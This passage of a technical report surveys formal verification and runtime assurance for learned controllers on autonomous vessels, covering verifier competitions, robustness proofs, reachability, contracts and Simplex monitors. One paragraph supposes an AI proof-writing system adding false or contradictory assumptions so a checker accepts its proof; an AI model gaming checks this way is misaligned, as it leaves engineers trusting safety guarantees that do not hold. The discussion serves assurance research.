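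At this speed, engineers could repeat the whole set of proofs after every retraining. The five inputs have physical meanings and X can be an entire region of encounters, so one proof can cover many encounters. The proofs only concern the advice, however. Whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision also depends on how both aircraft move.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. In 2026, the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

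| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 61% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 53% | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 50% | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 46% | 10 |
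| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 8% | 955 |

Some tools entered only a few benchmarks, which lowers their share of instances solved. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, looks for a counterexample, tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It still solved 46 percent of the instances, so nearly half did not require branching. Vibecheck came second, although two people built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

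The 94 percent depends on the mix of benchmark instances, so it is not the chance that α,β-CROWN will succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark with tiny networks, and without them the figure is 91 percent. The proposers of several other benchmarks removed instances that were too easy. Results on individual benchmarks give a better idea of what the tool can do.

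| Benchmark | Weights | Numbers per input | Average time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,300 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
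| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*Results are for α,β-CROWN.*

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but solved only 62 percent of the instances for vision transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set X, and some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change.

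Most of the wrong answers have narrow explanations. Agate's author blamed a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and 140 of the 152 wrong answers from NeuralSAT and nnenum came from one benchmark, safeNLP. More seriously, the organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. They count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

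On the vision transformers, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks because no tool found a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The competition results therefore don't show whether its 200 proofs are a real advance or the result of a bug.

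One benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. It accounted for α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer and eight of NeuralSAT's. The organisers want more rigorous tests of soundness, less tuning of tools to individual benchmarks, and a fixed set of problems to measure progress from year to year. In the long term, they want every claimed proof to come with evidence that a separate program can check.

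The 2026 competition also tightened the rules on rounding by requiring a counterexample's input to lie exactly within X. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that were outside X by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it.

### How this compares with a ship's camera

Each picture from the example vessel's camera contains about 6.2 million numbers. Detectors usually shrink pictures first, and common versions of YOLO take 640 by 640 pixels, or 1.2 million numbers, which is eight times the input of VGG16. Lightweight versions of YOLO have only a few million weights, so input size is a bigger obstacle than network size.

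The competition included a YOLO detector, but its designers had replaced the main part with a much smaller network and reduced the pictures to 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 instances that at least one box would still report the same object after small changes to the pixels. In the full picture from the example vessel, a five-metre boat two kilometres away is about five pixels wide. In a picture 52 pixels across, it would be about a seventh of a pixel wide, too small for any detector to find.

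A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, is a closer match in size. Its network has 1.8 million weights, and each input consists of 1.2 million numbers. Four tools solved all six instances, each time by finding a counterexample, so the competition produced no proof for inputs as large as those of a full-sized detector.

Large language models are much further out of reach. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier able only to run the model would have to try them all in the worst case. A practical proof therefore needs a set of inputs whose structure it can exploit, such as sentences that follow a fixed grammar.

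Existing results cover small parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds for individual attention layers in GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and is tiny by current standards. Attention layers determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. Bounds on one layer do not limit what the whole model will write. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes the list as input.

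### What a proof about one picture covers

Most results for image networks concern local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input if changing each number in the input by at most δ never changes the label. Images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a typical test lets every value change by one or two. Robustness to larger changes is generally harder to verify. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds for a δ of 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and four hours for 0.1.

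Such a proof is useful against slight sensor noise or an opponent who can make small changes to the pixels, but fog causes much larger changes. Suppose thin fog replaces 10 percent of the light from a dark hull with pale grey. If the hull has a brightness of 60 and the fog 200, the hull's brightness rises to 74. This change of 14 steps is seven times the limit in a test that allows two.

Raising the limit to 14 would not solve the problem. X would then include every pattern of speckle of that strength, including patterns that hide a five-pixel boat, and the property would probably be false. It is better to describe the fog directly:

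foggy picture = (1 − t) × clear picture + t × grey, for t between 0 and 0.5.

X now has only one free number, so a proof may be much easier even though the pixels change a lot. The proof would still cover only uniform fog over one photograph, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Researchers call these semantic changes because they correspond to something a person could name. Several 2026 benchmarks include them, though some are more relevant to ships than others. MetaRoom covers small movements of an indoor camera, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a vessel that rolls by one degree turns its camera 4,000 times as far as that rotation.

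When no simple formula describes a change in appearance, researchers can train a second network to generate the images. In one benchmark, this generator draws a car at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network, and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN proved eight of 21 instances and disproved 12. This approach can cover large changes in appearance, but only those the generator has learned to draw. If its training data had no catamarans, the proof does not cover them. A better verifier would not fix this, because the generator needs data on the new hull shape.

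Charles River Analytics says that its Navy-funded toolbox, TOOL-VAN, extends each test picture to a range of contrasts, lighting conditions and weather. The user drags and drops a model into the program, which chooses a verification method and reports on the model's expected behaviour. This would reduce the need for experts, which the Navy had complained about. The company's description includes no measured results, and its claim that the toolbox works "at scale" is hard to assess without the size of the networks and the share of properties it proves.

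Even if every local proof succeeds, the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the images engineers chose, and the vessel's next image will almost certainly lie outside them. An onboard computer could try to verify each new image, but the camera takes several a second, and the competition allows 100 seconds or more for many of its image instances. Proofs about images are therefore mostly useful for getting more information from a test set.

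### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole neighbourhood of each picture, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst output those bounds allow. More units then stay in one state throughout the neighbourhood, so the verifier has fewer units to split.

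This reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, on which ordinary networks can exceed 95 percent accuracy. A picture counts as "certified" if the network labels it correctly and α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for it.

| Network | Allowed change | Correct | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
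| Wider | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8 steps | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

A boat detector that lost this much accuracy would miss more boats in ordinary weather in exchange for a guarantee about tiny changes to its pictures. The guarantee is worth that loss only if an opponent is likely to make such changes. The two-step results also show that a wider network can be more accurate but harder to verify. Across these four networks and two trained on another data set, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing in total.

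Designers can instead limit how strongly any change in the input can affect the output, a limit known as a Lipschitz bound. The limits of successive layers multiply, so if each of ten layers can at most double a change, the guarantee for the whole network allows a 1,024-fold increase, even if the real effect is far smaller. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that strict limits also prevent transformers from making the sharp switches of attention between tokens that some tasks require.

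The trade-off between accuracy and provability is more favourable for a learned planner with only a few inputs. The verifier can cover whole ranges of encounters, and a modest loss of accuracy may be acceptable if it makes it possible to prove that the planner never turns towards a nearby boat.

### Can engineers trust the proof?

A verifier usually analyses a network as if it calculated with exact numbers. The computer on the vessel uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that may vary from one run to the next.

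Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and unsound for the one that runs. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions and behave differently on certain computers. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help unless the vessel's computer used it too.

These networks were deliberately built to be malicious. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so engineers can reduce the risk by requiring the proof to hold with a margin. A navy that buys networks from outside suppliers has more reason to worry. It could require fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound, or require the supplier to specify the exact hardware and order of operations.

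The verifier may also contain bugs, as the competition's wrong answers show. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifiers are usually too complicated to verify. Instead, a verifier can produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

For the small network above, the certificate would be a tree with two branches, one for each side of x = 0. On the positive side, y = x and x is at most 1, but breaking the requirement would require y to be more than 1.5. The checker combines these statements, gets 1.5 < 1, and rejects the branch. The other branch works the same way. In a real certificate, each branch lists the multipliers that turn its inequalities into such a contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that if a rounding error has caused a mistake in the verifier's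 work on a branch, the check fails there and the user gets a warning.

The first proof checker for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, itself used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a language that let the researchers prove the new checker correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the solver that produced them.

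The main drawback of a certificate is its size, which grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this number can be exponential in the number of units. Storing a certificate can take a lot of memory even for small networks. A certificate also protects only against mistakes in the verifier. If it describes the ideal network, without rounding, a correct checker will accept it even when rounding makes the network on the vessel behave differently.

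## Can a proof cover the whole vessel?

A correct proof about a network still leaves out the hull, the water and everything that happens after the network produces its output. Suppose engineers prove that a learned planner always orders full reverse thrust when an obstacle is less than 200 metres ahead. If the vessel is moving at v = 10 metres per second and can slow down by only B = 0.1 metres per second each second, its stopping distance is

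v²/(2B) = 10²/(2 × 0.1) = 500 metres.

A vessel can hit an obstacle even when its planner meets its requirement. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that checking a network's inputs and outputs cannot by itself establish safety, because it ignores the physics of the feedback loop. A proof about the vessel therefore has to cover the closed loop over time.

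### Computing every state the vessel could reach

One way to do this is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the vessel could get to from given starting states within a given time. The program works in short steps:

1. Take a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's outputs for that whole set, using bound propagation.
3. Bound where those outputs could take the vessel before the network's next decision.
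4. Use the result as the new starting set, and repeat until the time limit.

If none of the sets contains a collision, every run from the starting states is safe until the time limit. A set must never leave out a state that the vessel could reach, so the program usually makes each set slightly too large, and the next step enlarges it again.

This error can grow quickly. Suppose a vessel starts up to 10 metres to either side of its planned track, and each second its controller removes half the remaining distance. After ten seconds the vessel is within a centimetre of the track. But interval arithmetic treats the position (−10 to 10 metres) and the correction (−5 to 5 metres) as unrelated, so it gives a range of −15 to 15 metres after one step and about −577 to 577 metres after ten.

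Better programs describe the position and the correction as functions of the same starting values, so most of the error cancels. They can also split the starting set. With 100 pieces, each 20 centimetres wide, even interval arithmetic keeps the final range within 6 metres of the track. But splitting each of six variables into 100 parts would produce a trillion pieces.

The ARCH competition applies such programs to systems controlled by neural networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, including these:

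| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result and computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | Four tools proved it in 0.1–3 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Three tools proved it in 3–66 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Two tools proved it in 2–7 min |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | Four tools proved it in 2–33 s |
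| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation in 2–7 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |

For the quadrotor, the slower of the two successful tools split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third tool could prove the property only after shrinking the range of each of six starting values by a factor of 100. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but one tool's reachable set "explodes over time". Another tool proved the property only after halving the range of starting velocities.

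The networks had at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and none processed camera images. The longest proof covered 20 seconds for a full set of starting states and 40 seconds for a reduced set. The two fast craft have 49 seconds between detection and impact, and the two ships have 12 minutes. The tools could solve almost the same problems as in 2025, although one tool became several times faster on some of them.

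The results also depend on how each tool models the system. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into the required range when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, which can only model a command that changes continuously, found a violation.

Another benchmark uses networks modelled on ACAS X. The aircraft start about 130 feet apart vertically, with one descending towards the other, and must stay more than 100 feet apart for ten seconds. At an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the aircraft keep this separation if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks, the tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

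### Proving safety for all time

A proof that covers 20 seconds may be enough for a short encounter, but not for a whole voyage. Deductive proof can remove the time limit. Engineers model the vessel as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with a computer's discrete decisions. They then look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that neither the motion nor the decisions can make false.

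For the vessel that must stop before an obstacle, let d be the distance to the obstacle. A suitable invariant is that the spare distance,

d − v²/(2B),

never falls below zero. While the vessel brakes, d shrinks at rate v and v shrinks at rate B. The first term therefore changes at rate −v and the second at rate +v, so the spare distance stays constant. If the computer decides once every T seconds, it may hold its speed only when

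d > vT + v²/(2B).

Otherwise it must brake. If T is one second, the vessel from the opening example must brake once the obstacle is within 510 metres. The proof covers every speed, deceleration and decision interval, and it holds for voyages of any length.

Such a rule is called a control envelope, because it limits the permitted actions without choosing among them. Teuber and colleagues check a neural network against an envelope that they first prove safe with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They then derive a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, which a network verifier checks in every state that the invariant allows. The planner that brakes only at 200 metres would fail this check. The condition often contains terms such as v², which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle, so the researchers built a tool that combines linear approximations with exact checks.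 For aircraft avoiding each other vertically, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios and mapped all the unsafe regions in others.

Proofs about ACAS X itself also rely on envelopes. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the system's main lookup table has 29,212,664 regions, which would give at least half a trillion cases to check. Researchers instead proved that following a given advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision within certain combinations of distance, height and climb rate, called "safe regions". Engineers must still check that the advisories keep the aircraft inside these regions.

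The proofs also assume that pilots respond as expected. The ACAS X specification allows a pilot five seconds to react to a first advisory, followed by an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. A pilot in level flight who responds this way to an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute would gain 100 feet within about 10.6 seconds of receiving it. A pilot who took ten seconds to react would have gained about one foot by then.

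Earlier proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which both aircraft can manoeuvre, and proved that under stated conditions the first can always avoid a collision. They had to limit the other aircraft's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. A naval vessel has the same problem with a faster hostile boat.

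The marine proofs are much less advanced. In *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) used Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, to study a safety controller for the C-Worker 5, an uncrewed survey boat. They modelled the boat as a point mass, without wind or water resistance, and included only stationary obstacles. They proved, for example, that the boat keeps its heading when its acceleration points straight ahead, and that the controller switches to a slower, more cautious mode when an obstacle is near. They did not prove that the boat avoids collisions, because they left the behaviour of the collision-avoidance mode unspecified. A follow-up, *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021), also proved basic facts about a boat's motion. Torben's thesis, *Formal approaches to design and verification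 of safe control systems*, notes that the maritime industry has no tradition of using formal methods.

### What would cheaper proofs change?

One reason is the amount of human work a proof takes. An early ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates the geometric part. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) makes it easier to change a model that engineers have already proved safe. In its ACAS X example, the original proof described the safe region in a form that was awkward to compute, and the proof for a more explicit form followed easily from the original proof.

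AI systems that write proofs could reduce the work further. As with certificates from network verifiers, engineers would have to trust only the proof checker, not the system that wrote the proof. They could redo the proof after every software update. *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, by Redfield of the US Naval Research Laboratory, lists a related open problem: how to prove, without repeating the whole verification, that a patch adds no new failures. That problem would matter much less if repeating the verification took an hour of computing. With less work per proof, engineers could also add wind, currents and moving obstacles to simple models like the one for the C-Worker 5.

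But a proof checker does not check whether the model matches the sea. The vessel that needs 500 metres to stop takes 100 seconds to do so, and a following current of one metre per second would carry it another 100 metres in that time. The proof about the spare distance would still be valid for its model, which assumes still water. An AI system that is free to choose the assumptions could make the proof easier by adding one that rarely holds, or two that contradict each other. The checker would accept the proof, so a person who knows the vessel has to read the assumptions.

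People also have to judge whether the requirement itself is sound. In the ACAS X benchmark, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from overlapping horizontally when the ten-second test ends, so a "violation" may be a change of height early enough to be harmless. The COLREGs pose a more serious problem. *Constraint Programming-Based Verification of COLREG Safety* (2025) found symmetrical encounters in which vessels could come dangerously close if they all made the same decision, and suggested that the rules may be ambiguous. A proof that each vessel follows the rules would not rule out such an encounter.

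Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, gives naval evidence of how far a specification can fall short. He wrote a specification for landing a helicopter autonomously and analysed it with a theorem prover. He also examined flight tests of an existing autonomous landing system, which could land under controlled conditions but failed in unanticipated situations where a pilot would use judgement. A proof about the anticipated conditions would not have prevented those failures.

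### Dividing the proof into contracts

None of these methods can handle a camera, a detector, a tracker, a planner and a hull in a single calculation. Contract-based design divides the problem by giving each component a contract that states what it guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Engineers then check that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of others.

Suppose the example vessel has these contracts for a head-on encounter with another fast craft:

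| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight; a craft longer than 5 m | Detects the craft before it comes within 1.5 km, and continues to detect it |
| Tracker | Continuous detections | Confirms a track within 5 s, with a position error below 50 m |
| Planner and hull | Track first reported at 1,200 m or more; error below 50 m; closing speed at most 41 m/s; other craft holds its course | Reported distance never falls below 250 m |

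The craft can come 205 metres closer while the tracker confirms it, so its true distance is then at least 1,295 metres. The reported distance could be 50 metres less, at 1,245 metres, which still satisfies the planner's assumption. The planner and hull keep the reported distance above 250 metres, so the true distance stays above 200 metres.

This calculation also gives the minimum detection range, which is 1,200 + 50 + 205 = 1,455 metres. If haze cuts the range to 1,400 metres, the proof no longer applies. The vessel may still avoid the other craft, but the contracts don't guarantee it.

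Engineers also have to look for dependencies in the other direction. A sharp turn might blur the pictures and push the tracking error above 50 metres. The tracker's contract would then have to assume a maximum rate of turn, and the planner would have to guarantee that the vessel never exceeds it.

In *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (2023), Torben, Smogeli and colleagues applied this approach to an autonomous passenger ferry. They identified hazards, wrote a contract for the whole vessel, and divided it step by step into contracts for the vessel's parts. They wrote the contracts in the language of Z3, an automated theorem prover that can check whether the contracts fit together. Simulation tests then check whether each component meets its contract.

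Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, developed the method further for a Norwegian ferry. This ferry follows a fixed path and avoids obstacles only by changing speed, which makes its planner simpler than the example vessel's. The planner's contract has four assumptions:

- Someone has entered a valid route and a safe minimum distance.
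- The data on obstacles are accurate enough.
- The data on the ferry's own position and motion are accurate enough.
- The positioning system moves the ferry accurately enough.

In return, the planner guarantees that its next command keeps the ferry safe despite those inaccuracies. The first assumption depends on the person or system responsible for the ferry, so the argument relies partly on human work. The other three require "a minimum (agreed) accuracy", but the paper gives no figures. Glomsrud and colleagues left open how to derive the tests, pass criteria and simulator requirements from the contracts. The study therefore shows how to organise the evidence but does not yet prove that the ferry keeps its distance.

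### The perception contract

The missing accuracy figures are hardest to supply for perception. Engineers may be able to prove that the planner meets its contract, but they cannot prove that the detector finds every craft within 1.5 kilometres. They can only test the detector and estimate how often it fails.

Suppose testers stage 3,000 daylight encounters and both the detector and the tracker meet their contracts in all of them. By the same arithmetic as for trials at sea, the testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that perception fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. If the planner's proof and its other assumptions hold, the vessel keeps its 200 metres in at least 999 encounters out of 1,000. This is true only if the staged encounters resemble real ones. Even then, a vessel with ten such encounters a day could have three or four a year that the proof does not cover.

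Testing the detector and tracker together in the same 3,000 encounters gives a stronger result than having two suppliers test them separately. If each component has 3,000 successes in separate tests, the upper limits on their failure rates add up to one in 500, and the combined confidence may drop to 90 percent.

Testers can also measure how errors grow as sensors get worse. Costello simulated 729 combinations of error in an aircraft's radar and infrared sensor. He then fitted equations that predict the error in another aircraft's position at ranges of 10 and 20 nautical miles. Similar equations for the example vessel could show when its tracking error is likely to exceed 50 metres, but not how often the detector misses a boat.

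Some researchers include probability in the proof. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a model of random aircraft motion, and calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. That limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

A conditional result is still useful. It gives the perception team a specific target of 1,455 metres instead of a general demand for accuracy. When engineers retrain the detector, they have to repeat the perception tests, but the planner's proof remains valid. The vessel can also monitor some of the assumptions, such as daylight, during operation.

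Such a result can also mislead, because people may remember that engineers "proved" a separation of 200 metres but forget the assumptions. Those assumptions are most likely to fail in glare, spray or an attack, when the guarantee matters most. A proof about the planner also does little to make the whole vessel safer if perception fails much more often. For example, if an unproved planner would fail in one encounter in 10,000 and perception in one in 1,000, proving the planner perfect lowers the upper limit on their combined failures only from 11 to 10 per 10,000 encounters.

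## What keeps a system safe in cases nobody checked, and will it act in time?

The contracts for the two fast craft stop applying when haze cuts the detection range to 1,400 metres, but the vessel still has to avoid the other craft. Engineers prepare for such cases with runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simpler, trusted one when the complex controller nears an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a practical complement to testing and proof while complete verification of realistic learning systems remains infeasible.

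### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues in the 1990s and explained in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

- The primary controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network or a person, and nobody has fully verified it.
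- The backup controller is simple enough to verify and always has a safe command ready.
- The monitor watches the vessel's state and the primary controller's output.
- The switching rule determines which command reaches the rudder and throttle.

The switching rule is the difficult part, because a vessel can meet every safety requirement and still be unable to avoid breaking one soon afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always regain control and keep the system safe.

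If the monitor checks every T seconds, the primary controller may continue only if every state the system could reach in the next T seconds lies in the recovery region. Otherwise the backup must take over immediately, while it can still keep the system safe.

Take the vessel that needs 500 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Under the rule in the previous section, it held its speed between checks and had to brake once an obstacle was within 510 metres. An unverified planner might accelerate instead. If the throttle can add A metres per second each second, and the brakes remove B, the vessel must switch to its backup when the distance falls to

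vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

With A and B both 0.1, this distance is 520 metres if the monitor checks every second and 710 metres if it checks every ten seconds, so a slower monitor has to intervene much earlier.

This argument doesn't depend on how the planner works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when they change the primary controller. An owner who retrains a planner every week would lose most of the evidence from sea trials, but could keep the proof about the monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and they advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the whole job, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack.

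Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance for a simple vessel, while for a complicated one the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. The monitor predicts where the planner's next command would take the vessel, simulates the backup from there, and accepts the command only if the simulated run ends somewhere the vessel can stay safe indefinitely. However, predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

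*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that runtime checks can replace a proof that the backup controller is safe. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on the checking program and its model of the aircraft.

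### Barrier functions and shields

A Simplex system replaces the whole command at once and may switch back and forth near the boundary, as the collision warning did in the Port of Los Angeles simulation. Designers can reduce this switching by keeping the backup in control until the vessel meets a separate release condition.

A control barrier function corrects the command more gradually. It is a function h of the vessel's state that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. A filter chooses the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

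dh/dt ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all.

For the stopping example, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/(2B). With k set to 0.02 per second, the filter has this effect on a vessel moving at 10 metres per second:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 1,000 m | Full acceleration |
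| 1,000 m | 500 m | Holding speed, but not accelerating |
| 750 m | 250 m | Braking at half strength or more |
| 500 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

The filter begins to restrict the vessel much earlier than the Simplex rule would, but the vessel slows smoothly. A larger k would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt.

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a barrier filter on three different uncrewed vessels and a boat with a human driver. The filter assumes that every other vessel will make the worst possible move. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar filter on marine robots, in which that move is a hard turn at full speed towards the vessel using the filter.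 Paine and colleagues got the best safety and efficiency by combining their filter with software that follows the COLREGs. That software avoids most emergencies, and the filter handles the rest.

Their guarantee requires the vessel to know the other craft's position, heading, and limits on speed and rate of turn. The vessel must also be able to move at least as fast as the other craft. The model ignores momentum, which may be acceptable for small craft but not for a vessel that takes 100 seconds to stop. In crowded water, the combined constraints from several neighbouring craft may rule out every command.

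Knowing the other craft's position is often the hardest condition to meet. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) presents a barrier filter designed for cases in which the tracking software's estimate of its own error is wrong. In simulations with ten other ships, more than were used in training, the vessel succeeded 82.0 percent of the time, which may be better than other methods but is far from a guarantee.

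A shield restricts a learned planner to commands that another program has checked. Krasowski and Althoff used constructed scenarios to test a rule-compliant planner that chooses from 49 commands. When the vessel must give way, the shield checks up to 200 seconds ahead and removes every command that would not lead to a manoeuvre the formalised COLREGs allow.

| Planner | Reached its destination | Collided | Time under emergency control |
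|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for following the rules, no shield | 90.7% | 2.85% | – |
| Same planner, shield added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with the shield | 86.3% | 0% | 6.2% |

The researchers think the shield pushed the second planner into situations it had rarely met in training. On 49 encounters from recorded traffic, which were easier, adding the shield afterwards lowered the planner's success rate only from 84.7 to 82.4 percent. The result limits the advantage of being able to change the primary controller, because a shield may keep a new planner safe without retraining, but the planner may then be of little use.

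The proof covers compliance with the formalised rules but does not rule out collisions. The COLREGs do not specify how to minimise risk in an emergency, so Krasowski and Althoff could not verify their last-minute manoeuvre. They also assumed that there were only two vessels and that the planner had the other vessel's exact position.

### The last moment to switch

The two fast craft close at 41 metres per second. Suppose the tracker is already following the other craft, and the backup's emergency turn takes eight seconds instead of the fifteen allowed for an ordinary turn in the opening example.

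| Step | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the other craft's latest movement | 1 s | 41 m |
| Decide to switch | 0.5 s | 20.5 m |
| Move the rudder and throttle | 1.5 s | 61.5 m |
| Turn clear | 8 s | 328 m |
| Total | 11 s | 451 m |

The switch must therefore begin while the craft are still more than about 450 metres apart. A tracking error of 50 metres adds to this distance, and a monitor that runs once a second could add another 41 metres, for a total of about 540 metres. The vessel needs even more room if the other craft might turn the same way.

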